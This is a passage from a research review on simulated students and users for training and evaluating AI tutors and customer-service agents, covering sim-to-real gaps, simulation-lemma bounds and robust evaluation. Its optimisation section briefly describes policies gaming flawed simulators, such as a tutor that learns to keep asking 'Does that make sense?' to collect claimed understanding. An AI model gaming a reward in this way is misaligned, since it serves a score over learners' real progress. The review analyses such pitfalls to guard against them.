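*Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (Ormerod and Kim, 2026) used much more data, with 13.88 million answers to 4,848 multiple-choice maths questions. Ormerod and Kim divided ability into 20 bands and calculated how often students in each band would choose each option. They then trained two Qwen3.5 models to produce the same probabilities. The prompt includes the correct answer, so the model does not have to simulate ignorance of it. Instead, it predicts how many students in each band will choose it.

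The questions came from 970 templates, and Ormerod and Kim held out every question from 146 of them for testing, so the model could not rely on near-copies of training questions. The larger model's difficulty estimates correlated with the real difficulties at 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the better of two models trained to predict difficulty directly from the question. By the rough conversion used earlier, 0.85 is equivalent to testing each question on about 20 real students. This is useful for a test publisher that already holds the records, but far less accurate than a field test.

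Discrimination was again much harder to recover, with a correlation of 0.31, slightly below the 0.34 and 0.35 from the two direct methods. Ormerod and Kim suggest that dividing ability into bands loses information about how steeply success rises with ability. The correlation for the guessing parameter was 0.48, well above those from the direct methods. Ormerod and Kim trained the model on the popularity of every option but report results only for these three item properties, so the study does not show how well the model predicts which wrong answers students choose.

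### One simulator for each student

These trained simulators represent students at a given ability, so two students with the same ability get the same simulator. *StudentSim* trains a simulator for each person. Few students have enough records for this, so Yang and colleagues first train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the pooled records of many students in the same subject, which teaches it the mistakes that students have in common. They then train a separate copy further on each student's records to add what is particular to that student. In chess, performance fell when they replaced the pooled records with repeated records from a single player.

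The simulators were evaluated on each student's later records, using two scores. Fidelity measures how closely the simulator matches what the student did. In chess, this is the share of positions where the simulator chose the move the player made, and in maths, the share of questions where it chose the option the student chose. In English writing, fidelity measures whether the simulated essays have the learner's error rate and mix of error types. Responsiveness measures how often the simulator moves from a wrong answer to the correct one after reading a tutor's guidance.

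| | Chess | English writing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in pooled training | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Pooled records | 100,000 | 7,800 | 23,400 |
| Students with their own simulator | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Training records for each of them | 1,000 | 73 | 153 |
| Fidelity, GPT-5.4 with a prompt | 0.232 | 0.514 | 0.612 |
| Fidelity, StudentSim | 0.515 | 0.562 | 0.638 |
| Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 with a prompt | 0.719 | 0.595 | 0.710 |
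| Responsiveness, StudentSim | 0.907 | 0.642 | 0.918 |

StudentSim's gain in fidelity over GPT-5.4 is large only in chess, where GPT-5.4 is a weak comparison because it was not built to predict chess moves. Maia2, a model trained on human games and given only a player's rating, matched 45% of the moves. StudentSim therefore beats a good model of players in general by about 6 percentage points. In maths, its lead over GPT-5.4 is less than 3 points on 990 answers, which could be chance.

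Responsiveness rewards simulated students for reaching the correct answer rather than for doing what the real student did next. In chess and maths, a language model wrote the guidance, which no real student saw, and a chess engine or an answer key supplied the reply that counted as correct. Real teachers wrote the feedback on the English essays, but the target was still the corrected phrase. The training records follow the same pattern, so the simulated students learn to accept guidance.

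Suppose a hint helps 40% of real players find the right move. A simulator that reproduced every player's response exactly would have a responsiveness of 0.40, while one that always followed the hint would score higher, at 1.00. A developer who used the second simulator to judge a tutor would think the hint worked for everybody.

Yang and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a simulated student should be teachable, because a tutor in training learns nothing from one that never changes its answer. They leave it to controlled studies to establish how real students would respond. But a tutor in training also needs to see unhelpful advice fail, and all the guidance in this test pointed towards the right answer. The test does not show whether a simulator responds to the guidance or solves the problem again, as the models in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* appeared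 to do. Some evidence favours StudentSim. In one chess position, it found a queen check after a series of questions that never named the square, and GPT-5.4 did not. By comparison, Maia2, which cannot read guidance, reached the correct move 27% of the time.

### Data needed, transfer and remaining errors

The methods differ both in the data they need and in which faults they repair:

| Method | Human answers used to build it | Level | Spread | Wrong answers | Learning |
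|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory limit | None | Much closer | No clear gain beyond chance | Not compared | Not modelled |
| Skill profiles, uniform | None | Often too low | Much closer with strong models | Not compared | Not modelled |
| Skill profiles, weighted | 536 students' answers | Close for most models | Close with strong models | Not compared | Not modelled |
| Knowledge graph | None | Set by hand | Set by hand | Mostly random options | Not modelled |
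| SMART | 10,834 or about 85,000 | Drawn from human abilities | Drawn from human abilities | Not compared one by one | Not modelled |
| Ormerod and Kim's model | 13.88 million, including test questions | Built into each ability band | Built into the bands | Trained on them, results not reported | Not modelled |
| StudentSim | 7,800 to 100,000 pooled, plus 73 to 1,000 per student | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Somewhat closer | One correction, not checked against students |

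Some methods marked "None" still require human work. Skill profiles need experts to identify the skills a test requires, and the knowledge graph needs people to check the steps of every question. That work may be worthwhile for a stable algebra course, but it would be hard to repeat for a test that changes every month. The memory limit needs no such preparation, but it applies only when the answer depends on a text that the program can remove.

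A test publisher mainly cares about new questions. SMART and Ormerod and Kim's model provide the best evidence here, because their training excluded whole questions or templates. Skill profiles could also work on new questions if the list of skills still covers them. This is plausible but not established, because Zhou and colleagues tested the profiles on only one old set of 15 problems. StudentSim was tested on predicting the same person's later answers, which matters more for tutoring than for writing tests.

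Transfer to new populations is largely untested. Wherever these researchers fitted a simulator to human answers, they tested it on people from the same population as the training data. A simulator trained on one country's sixth-graders may have learned how those children write and what their schools teach, as well as anything general about reading ability. The simulators of individual students also depend on unusually active students. The median learner in the English-writing data has three essays, and more than two-thirds have five or fewer, so most learners could not have a simulator of their own. Those who could may differ from the rest in how they learn.

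Researchers have come closest to fixing the faults for which they have the most human data. Testing agencies have millions of records of right and wrong answers, enough to set a simulator's ability level and estimate how hard its questions should be. Records that include a student's mistake, the tutor's exact reply and what the student did next are much rarer. Fine-tuning on tutoring chats uses such records, but it brought only a small improvement on specific errors. None of the methods in the table learns from what real students did after a tutor's guidance, so a better match on a test gives little reason to expect a simulator to learn realistically.

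## How simulator error changes the best policy

A developer who trains or tests a tutor on simulated students wants the policy that will work best on real ones. Some simulator errors don't change which policy looks best, but others make a worse policy look better. Unless they name a source, the worked examples in this section use invented numbers, so they show how errors can affect the choice of policy but not how large the effects are in practice.

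### When to stop practising

Suppose 20% of students already have a skill. At each exercise, a simulated student without the skill has a 40% chance of learning it, and a real student has a 10% chance. If T is the learning rate, the share of students with the skill after n exercises is

share with the skill = 1 − 0.8 × (1 − T)ⁿ

In the simulator, the share of students who have the skill passes 95% at the sixth exercise, so a developer looking for the shortest adequate lesson would set six exercises. Real students need 27 to reach the same level, and only 57% of them have the skill after six.

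The opposite error wastes students' time. If the simulated students learned more slowly than the real ones, the developer would set 27 exercises for students who needed six. Noh and colleagues measure this waste as overpractice, which is continued practice of a skill the student has already mastered.

For other decisions, the same error doesn't change the best policy. If a tutor has 12 exercises to divide between two equally hard skills, six each is the best split at either learning rate, even though the simulator predicts 96% mastery and real students reach 57%.

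A tutor that tracks each student's answers can correct part of the error. Suppose it uses BKT, with a guess rate of 0.2 and a slip rate of 0.1, and ends practice when the estimated chance of mastery reaches 95%. BKT also needs a learning rate, and a developer who takes it from the simulator will set it at 0.4. Each cell below gives the share of students who have the skill when practice ends, and the average number of exercises.

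| Stopping rule | Simulated students (learn at 0.4) | Real students (learn at 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Six exercises for everyone | 96%, 6 | 57%, 6 |
| BKT with a learning rate of 0.4 | 97%, 4.0 | 81%, 7.8 |
| BKT with a learning rate of 0.1 | over 99%, 5.4 | 96%, 11 |
| 27 exercises for everyone | over 99%, 27 | 95%, 27 |

Tracking helps even with the wrong learning rate, because slow learners make more mistakes and the tutor keeps them practising. But 19% of the real students still leave without the skill. When a student gets the first exercise wrong, the tracing model raises its estimate of the probability that the student has the skill from 0.20 to 0.42, because its learning rate overstates how much one exercise teaches. With the correct rate, the estimate would be 0.13. Two right answers at the start raise the estimate to 0.952 and end practice, whereas the correct rate would give 0.87.

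Testing this tutor on the simulator would not reveal the fault, because the tracing model describes the simulated students exactly. Noh and colleagues avoid this circularity by using BKT only to track their simulated learners, whose answers come from a different model. A developer could also refit the tracing model to real students' answers after launch, but by then the first students would already have left too early.

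### Questions at the wrong level

One simulated class in the study by Zhou and colleagues was 1.35 human standard deviations too able. A tutor that picks questions this class has a 50% chance of getting right will choose a difficulty of 1.35. An average real student, whose ability is 0, has about a 21% chance of getting such a question right.

An adaptive tutor would normally respond to the failures by switching to easier questions, but it will do so very slowly if it also takes the spread of ability from the simulator. The same simulated class had a standard deviation of only 0.22, so the tutor's prior puts almost every new student close to 1.35. The tutor needs at least 83 answers from a student before they carry as much weight as this prior. (The prior has a weight of 1/0.22², or 20.7, and each answer adds at most 0.25 under the Rasch model.) With the human standard deviation, four answers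 are enough if the student has even odds of getting each question right.

When simulated students vary too little in ability, a tutor also gains less from adapting to each one. If the tutor gives everyone questions at the class's average ability, the mean squared gap between ability and difficulty equals the variance of ability. This variance is 1 in the real class and 0.05 in the simulated one, so perfect adaptation could remove only a twentieth as much mismatch in simulation. If finding a student's level takes even a few placement questions, reinforcement learning may train the tutor to skip them because the better match isn't worth the time.

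A tutor trained on simulated students can learn not to diagnose mistakes if those students respond to feedback unrealistically. GPT-OSS's simulated students, for example, corrected 96% of their answers after targeted feedback and 93% after generic feedback. Suppose targeted feedback requires an extra exchange to find the misconception, for which the developer deducts 0.05 from the reward. The average reward is then 0.91 with diagnosis and 0.93 with generic feedback, so the tutor learns to skip diagnosis. If real students corrected 60% of their answers after targeted feedback and 20% after generic feedback, diagnosis would be the better policy, with an average reward of 0.55 compared with 0.20.

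### How errors add up over a lesson

A tutor makes many decisions in a row, and an early error in the simulation changes every situation that follows. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, gives an upper bound on how far such errors can distort the estimate of a policy's value.

Suppose each step of a lesson earns a reward between 0 and 1, and each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before. The total is then at most 1 / (1 − γ), a quantity known as the effective horizon. Let ε be the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next situation at any step. If the simulator has the rewards right,

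error in the policy's value ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this limit grows with the square of the effective horizon, so a lesson twice as long allows about four times the error. Mistakes in the rewards matter less because their effect grows only in proportion to the horizon.

The limit is loose, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why. The usual proof lets the simulator misplace a further ε of the probability at every step. With ε at 5%, it would have misplaced all of it after 20 steps. But the simulator can't misplace the same probability twice, so at least 0.95²⁰, or 36%, is still in the right place. Counting this way gives a lower limit:

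error in the policy's value ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − ε))

With γ at 0.95, the largest possible total reward is 20, and the two limits compare as follows:

| Probability misplaced per step | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 19.0 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 38.0 | 13.1 |

At 10% simulator error, the original lemma's limit is uninformative because it allows an error of 38 on a scale that ends at 20. Lobel and Parr construct a pair of two-state worlds whose values differ by exactly their own limit, so no lower limit can hold in general.

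Lobel and Parr's formula can still be far too pessimistic about a particular simulator. In the earlier example, students learn at a rate of 0.4 in simulation and 0.1 in reality. If the tutor earns 1 for every exercise at which the student has the skill, endless practice earns a total of 18.14 in the simulator and 14.48 in reality, an error of 3.66. For a difference of 0.3 in learning rates, the formula allows an error of up to 17, and the original lemma allows up to 114. Both allow for the worst case in every situation, but this simulator is wrong only about students who haven't yet learned the skill.

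*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the error over the situations the policy reaches in the simulator. This version is more useful to a developer checking one fixed policy, because it excludes errors in situations that policy never reaches. None of these formulas gives a practical guarantee for a language-model student, because calculating ε requires knowing how likely a real student is to respond in each possible way at each point in a lesson. A developer who already had those probabilities would have little need for a simulator.

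Using the simulator to choose a policy is riskier than using it to evaluate a given one. Lobel and Parr show that the chosen policy can fall short of the best one by up to twice the limit on the error for a single policy, because the simulator may underestimate the best policy's value and overestimate the chosen one's.

### How optimisation finds the simulator's mistakes

Suppose a developer tries 20 tutoring policies that all work equally well on real students, and the simulator misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. The policy with the highest simulated score will look about 9 points better than it is, on average. With 1,000 policies, the exaggeration grows to about 16 points, because the largest of 1,000 errors tends to be bigger than the largest of 20, even though the simulator is equally accurate in both cases.

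Reinforcement learning searches much harder than this, and the policy it trains can trigger the same error many times within a lesson. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a simulator with 99% average accuracy may fail at one crucial step that the optimiser learns to reach repeatedly. For example, a simulated student might claim to understand whenever the tutor asks "Does that make sense?" If the reward counts such claims, the tutor will learn to keep asking.

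The search for the best policy also moves away from the kind of tutoring recorded in the data. Developers fit simulators to records of ordinary lessons, so a simulator is least reliable when a tutor does something unusual. The model-based reinforcement learning survey describes a second version of the simulation lemma that accounts for this with an extra term, which grows as the new policy departs from the one that produced the data.

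Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator against an opponent that searches for the policy with the largest gap between simulated and real value. The simulator then learns to reduce that gap. In their control experiments, this cut prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in simulation came close to the best possible real performance. The method would be hard to use in education because it needs fresh real data on the policies that exploit the simulator, which for a tutor means giving real students lessons that the developer expects to be bad.

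Their standard of fidelity is still useful. A simulator is good enough if every policy of interest has the same value in the simulator as in reality, even if it omits irrelevant detail. So a simulated student doesn't need to type like a teenager unless the typing affects what the tutor does or how well the tutoring works.

An optimiser can also exploit what a simulator leaves out. In *PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026), a program learned to choose between teaching, quizzing and reviewing for simulated students who never forgot anything. It reached mastery in 25 to 26 steps, compared with 37 for a fixed rotation, and chose quizzes most often and reviews least often. Reviewing had no special value because there was no forgetting to prevent, while correct quiz answers earned an extra point. The evidence is modest, since quizzes made up at most 38.6% of choices, compared with 33.3% under equal use,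 and the random comparison policy oddly averaged exactly 37.33 steps with no variation between runs. Still, the design could not have favoured spaced review, however well it works on real students.

### Testing a policy on several student models

In the table of stopping rules above, lowering BKT's learning rate from 0.4 to 0.1 makes fast learners do 1.4 more exercises but raises mastery among slow learners from 81% to 96%. A developer who doesn't know which kind of student to expect would probably choose the lower rate as a precaution.

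*Robust Evaluation Matrix* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2017) turned this precaution into a method. The developer fits several plausible student models to existing data, then simulates every policy with every model. The results form a matrix with a row for each policy and a column for each student model. If a policy wins under the model used to design it but loses under the others, its win probably depends on errors in that model.

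They developed the method after an experiment with a fractions tutor for fourth- and fifth-graders, in which none of five policies did significantly better than the others. Before the experiment, they had relied on a single student model, which overestimated how well the adaptive policy would do.

The three researchers then used the matrix to choose a new policy for the same tutor. The policy ordered problems by how long they had taken earlier students, quickest first, and skipped problems whose skills were already mastered according to BKT. The student models predicted that this policy would beat an existing one by 0.31 to 2.23 points on a 16-point test, and most predicted a gain of at least one point.

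In the experiment, with 220 students, the new policy averaged 7.97 points and the old one 8.12. Students under the new policy improved slightly more from the pretest, by 1.55 points against 1.32, but the difference was not significant. The researchers found two likely reasons why the new policy did not clearly do better. These students differed from those in the earlier data, and every model assumed that a problem takes as long at the start of the course as it did when earlier students met it. Many of the quick problems had been quick because students reached them after a lot of practice, and they took much longer when they came first.

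Agreement between models is therefore informative only to the extent that the models differ. Several language models given the same persona prompt might all solve the problem on a second attempt, whatever feedback they receive, and a tutor that exploits this would score well in a matrix built from them.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *EVOL*, ran a related test on policies that plan a sequence of ten exercises from 100 maths topics. Their simulated student was a neural network trained on real answer records. After training the policies, they replaced this network with four others of the same design, trained on different subsets of the data. In a separate test, they kept the original network but changed how estimated mastery determined its answers. The student had answered correctly whenever estimated mastery was above 0.5 and incorrectly otherwise, and they changed this so that mastery was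 the probability of a correct answer.

A score of 1 below means that the student gained all the mastery there was to gain on the target topics.

| Policy | Original simulator | Average of four retrained simulators | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVOL, which imitates the best sequences from a search | 0.630 | 0.341 | 0.305 |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 0.558 | 0.250 | 0.267 |
| SASRec, a sequence model trained on EVOL's examples | 0.483 | 0.225 | 0.146 |
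| DLELP, which uses a map of related topics | 0.471 | 0.215 | 0.153 |
| CSEAL, an earlier method that also uses a map | 0.211 | 0.027 | −0.088 |

EVOL's gain fell by almost half on the retrained simulators, even though they predicted real students' answers about as accurately as the original simulator. So a simulator's predictive accuracy was a poor guide to how much a policy would achieve. This problem mattered less for choosing between policies, because the eight main methods kept the same order except that two in the lower half swapped places.

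This is reassuring for a developer who only wants to know which policy is best, but the test was mild. All five networks had the same design, so any mistake built into that design would affect every column. For example, Bang and colleagues mention that the design always makes two students with identical records learn in the same way, whatever their aptitude. They make no claim about gains for real students.

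### When reinforcement learning has helped students

Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill also published a 2019 review of 41 experiments that used reinforcement learning, broadly defined, to choose what real students should do next. In 21, a learned policy did significantly better than every policy it was compared with. Another 10 found no significant difference.

The success of learned policies depended heavily on the task. In experiments on flashcard learning, such as foreign vocabulary, they won in 11 of 14 cases. These policies used psychologists' detailed models of how people remember and forget separate facts. Where topics build on one another, as in most school maths, learned policies did not clearly win in any experiment. The student models in those experiments were built mostly from data alone, with little theory to constrain them.

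The headline figure also makes the method look more effective than it is. Of the experiments that found a benefit for all students or for the weaker ones, 71% had tested the learned policy only against random ordering or other policies not known to work well, compared with 35% of the remaining experiments. Only three of the 15 classroom experiments found a significant overall advantage.

Several of the successful teams had checked their policies under more than one student model, or by a method that needs no student model, while several of the unsuccessful teams had relied on a single model. This only weakly supports the matrix, because the successful teams often also had simpler tasks, and the fractions tutor's policy passed the check and still failed.

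Importance sampling needs no student model because it reweights records of real lessons. If a tutor chose between a hint and a worked example with equal probability, and a new policy would choose the hint 90% of the time, each recorded hint counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times and each worked example 0.2 times. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) used an unbiased method of this kind to compare policies for a game that teaches maths concepts, because they considered its players too poorly understood to simulate accurately. Players completed more levels under the selected policy than with a random or expert-designed order.

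The drawback is that it takes a lot of data. If the recorded tutor made 20 such choices at random, only about one lesson in a million will match a new policy that specifies all 20. *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data* (Girard, Minn and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by treating each question as a separate decision. Its policies choose a difficulty on a Rasch scale and receive a larger reward when a student answers a harder question correctly. They improved on the recorded policy in all four data sets, but the reward measures success on well-matched questions rather than learning. Records also can't show how students would respond to an explanation that no tutor has given, and a language-model student might help predict that.

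### The most faithful model is not always the best training partner

A robotics study from October 2026 gives reasons to doubt that the most realistic simulator is the best one for training a policy. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies against eight models of human drivers, and policies for receiving an object against six models of a person handing it over. They then tested each policy against separate versions of all the models, fitted to different human data.

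No measure of fidelity reliably picked the best training partner. Some measures worked well in one task or with one way of describing the movements, but picked one of the worst partners in another. Training with the same driver model used in the test was not always best either. When the other cars in the test followed IDM, a standard rule-based model, the policy trained with IDM drivers earned a reward of 26.9, and policies trained with five other models earned more.

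Three of those five were neural networks that crashed in 45 to 63% of their own runs, so they were poor imitations of motorway drivers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a policy learns to cope with trouble by training with difficult partners, provided the partners' behaviour has some structure. Drivers that accelerated and steered at random crashed even more often and made poor training partners.

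The study didn't test any policy with real people, and it trained each one only three times. Its overall scores are averages that include tests against the crash-prone and random drivers, which favours policies that have learned to handle bad driving. The IDM result doesn't depend on those averages, but it could reflect how easily a policy learns from each partner in a short training run.

The study suggests that training on a simulated class with more confused or stubborn students than a real one might produce a better tutor. Nobody has shown this with language-model students, and most prompted classes are too easy to offer this benefit. The argument also doesn't apply to testing, because a developer who wants to know how many students will have the skill after six exercises needs simulated students who learn at the human rate, whatever kind of students the tutor trained on.

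## Policies tried on simulated and then on real people

Calculations can show how a simulator's errors might mislead a developer, but testing whether they do requires real people. Developers can run one finished assistant with both simulated and real users and compare how often it succeeds. They can also train several assistants on different simulators and have people judge the results. Researchers have done both, mostly with customer-service and writing assistants, because they can recruit adults online to play a customer or draft a blog post.

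### One agent with simulated and real customers

An agent is a language model that can take actions as well as talk. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, gives the agent access to the records of an invented airline or online shop. A customer asks for something, such as a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and the agent has to follow company policy and change the records. Software then checks whether the final records are right and whether the agent gave the customer the information they needed. Normally a language model plays the customer, following written instructions.

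Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave those instructions to 451 people instead. Three separate groups of participants each covered all 165 tasks, and 31 simulators attempted the same tasks. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models as the customer, up to 77.8%. A developer who relied on the easiest simulator would therefore overestimate the agent's success rate with these participants by about 14 percentage points.

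The simulators were easier customers than people in several ways. They tended to give all their details at once, while a person might mention only that they needed help with a return. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns and 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues did not vary these habits separately, so we cannot tell from their study which of them made the agent more successful.

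However, the agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users or characters than it did with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues think these models had trouble following complex instructions, rather than being realistically difficult. A simulator that is both too cooperative and too confused could therefore match the human success rate.

The study combines six measures of similarity into an index from 0 to 100. One of the six compares the agent's success rate with simulated and real customers at five levels of task difficulty. This table shows some of the results for two OpenAI models, along with the agreement between the groups of participants:

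| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o | Between groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 73.5 | 71.2 | 92.7 |
| Match in communication style | 47.3 | 31.5 | 87.4 |
| Match in reactions to problems | 88.1 | 72.4 | 93.5 |
| Average error in success rate (percentage points) | 17.2 | 9.6 | 8.1 |

GPT-5.1 behaved more like a real customer, but GPT-4o gave a much better estimate of how often the agent would succeed, with an error close to the noise floor. A developer who picked a simulator by the overall index would choose the worse one for estimating success rates.

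### Errors that depend on the task and the customer

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, looked more closely at where the errors occur. They used 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent, and recruited eight groups of about 40 people and one group of 22. Six of the nine groups were American, and the others came from India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four tasks.

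To choose the tasks, the researchers had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times on each shop task. They then took three tasks at each number of successes from zero to five, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. With American participants it was 45.2%, so the simulated customers were slightly too easy for the agent overall.

The errors at particular levels of simulated success were much larger. The agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with Americans on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, and in only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded with one three times out of five. These errors partly cancel out in the average.

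The result for the hardest tasks is probably exaggerated. If the agent's true success rate on a task with simulated customers is 30%, it has about a one in six chance of failing all five runs, and the task would then be counted as having 0% success. A fresh set of simulated runs on the chosen tasks would have removed this bias. The bias is less likely to explain the drop from 60% to 39%. GPT-4o's average across all 115 shop tasks was 68%, so repeating the runs should, if anything, have raised the simulated figure. But each level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

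The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from a group of 22 people. The simulator also represented the Standard American English speakers better, with an average gap between simulated and real success rates of 11.7 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for the African American Vernacular English speakers. Differences between countries were small and not statistically significant.

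A single simulated success rate hides these differences and also depends on which model plays the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in that role, the same agent's success rate across all 115 shop tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9%.

Relying on simulated customers can also lead a developer to fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. The agent was to blame in 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the real ones, while the customer was to blame in 40% of the simulated failures and 62% of the real ones. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's execution and overlook its trouble with customers who misunderstand or leave things out.

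Some of those human errors may result from the experimental setup. Participants in both studies played roles from written instructions, so someone playing a customer could fail by misreading them. A real customer returning their own shoes can be vague about what they want, but wouldn't make that kind of error.

The software's score is also a doubtful standard. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked participants how the conversation had gone. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations the software marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. They may sometimes have been too generous, since a customer can't see the shop's records and might not notice a wrong entry. But a policy trained only on the software's score learns something quite different from how to satisfy customers.

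Attempts to fix the simulated customers with better prompts have had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues report that telling the simulated customers to be less polite narrowed the gap for some of the worst-matched groups. Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the error in success rates rose from 18 to 29 percentage points.

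### Choosing between agents

A developer who only has to choose the better of two agents can use a simulator that makes the task too easy, as long as it does so equally for both. Both studies compare simulated customers with humans on only one agent, so they can't show whether simulated customers would rank several agents correctly.

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined ranking directly by testing six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on web apps, games and other products. The simulator that came closest to a reference ranking of the agents was from Dou, Galley and colleagues' *SimulatorArena*, a benchmark built on 909 annotated conversations between people and language models. A different simulator, which Zhou, Hsu and colleagues had built from profiles of the real users, behaved most like those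 users.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also planted ten kinds of fault in a simulator, such as telling it to approve broken work, pursue the wrong goal or favour one agent, and checked whether fidelity scores fell. Four sets of measures adapted from earlier studies each caught at most six of the faults, and the set from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* caught none. None of the four sets caught the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' ranks. The team's own measures caught all ten faults, which is less impressive than it sounds because the team also designed the faults.

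Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend that developers compare agents broadly in simulation, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds. This costs less than repeating every task with people.

### Training assistants on different simulators

These comparisons test finished agents. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an assistant learns from the simulator.

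Their assistants all started as the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and their training differed only in the user simulator. In each training conversation, a simulated user with a goal, such as making a text more concise, talked with the assistant for up to five turns. Two other language models, which were given the goal, scored the conversation, and the assistant was trained on those scores with reinforcement learning.

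Suh and colleagues' main comparison was between two simulators built on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They only prompted the first to play a user, but fine-tuned the second on the users' messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person worked with two of three assistants: the starting model, the one trained against the role-player and the one trained against the fine-tuned simulator. At every turn the person saw two anonymous replies side by side and chose one, and the conversation continued from that reply. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants, making at least 450 choices per pair.

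| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against role-player, against starting model | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained against fine-tuned simulator, against starting model | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained against fine-tuned simulator, against trained against role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training the assistant against the role-player made no difference that people could detect, although it raised the assistant's score with that same role-player from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Training against the fine-tuned simulator produced a moderate improvement, but people still preferred the starting model's reply in about two out of five cases.

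This is strong evidence that the choice of simulator can change how well an assistant works with people. It doesn't show which feature of the simulator mattered, because fine-tuning changes many at once, including how much simulated users reveal, how clearly they write and what they do when they dislike an answer. The study also measured which reply people preferred, and people may prefer a tutor's reply that teaches them less.

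### Personas, model size and unfamiliar simulators

People judged only those three assistants. For other simulators, Suh and colleagues used WildBench, a set of 1,024 conversations held out from WildChat. The assistant writes the next reply in each conversation, and language models check it against a list of requirements written for that conversation.

One improved role-player began with a real user's first message, and another received a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user who expects quick answers. The table compares the starting model, which met 51.1% of the requirements, with assistants trained against all the simulators.

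| Simulator used for training | Win rate over starting model | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-player with a real first message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-player with a persona | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| The same, using newer Qwen3, 14B | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| The same, using newer Qwen3, 32B | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 7B | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 14B | 68.4% | 61.5% |
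| Fine-tuned simulator, 32B | 75.0% | 64.8% |

The persona version did better than the basic role-player but not clearly better than the version with a real first message, which it beat 51.0% of the time. The fine-tuned simulator of the same size beat the persona version 58.5% of the time.

A larger model helped the fine-tuned simulator more than the role-player. The assistant trained against the 32-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained against the 14-billion version 56.8% of the time. Between the two Qwen3 role-players, the larger gave a win rate of 53.3%, with an interval of 50.6 to 56.0%. Suh and colleagues report no significant gain from a larger role-player, which slightly understates this result, since the interval excludes 50%. Size therefore seems to help a role-player a little, though with so many comparisons, a single result this close to the threshold could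 be chance.

WildBench probably favours the fine-tuned simulators, because its conversations come from the same collection as their training data. The trial with people is a fairer test, but it included only the basic role-player, so it doesn't show whether people would notice the difference between a persona and fine-tuning.

Suh and colleagues also swapped simulators after training, to test whether an assistant had learned to do well only with the simulator it was trained with. They fine-tuned a second simulator on later conversations with different assistants and used it only for testing. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are comparable only within a row.

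| Simulator used for testing | Starting model | Trained against role-player | Trained against persona version | Trained against fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with a persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

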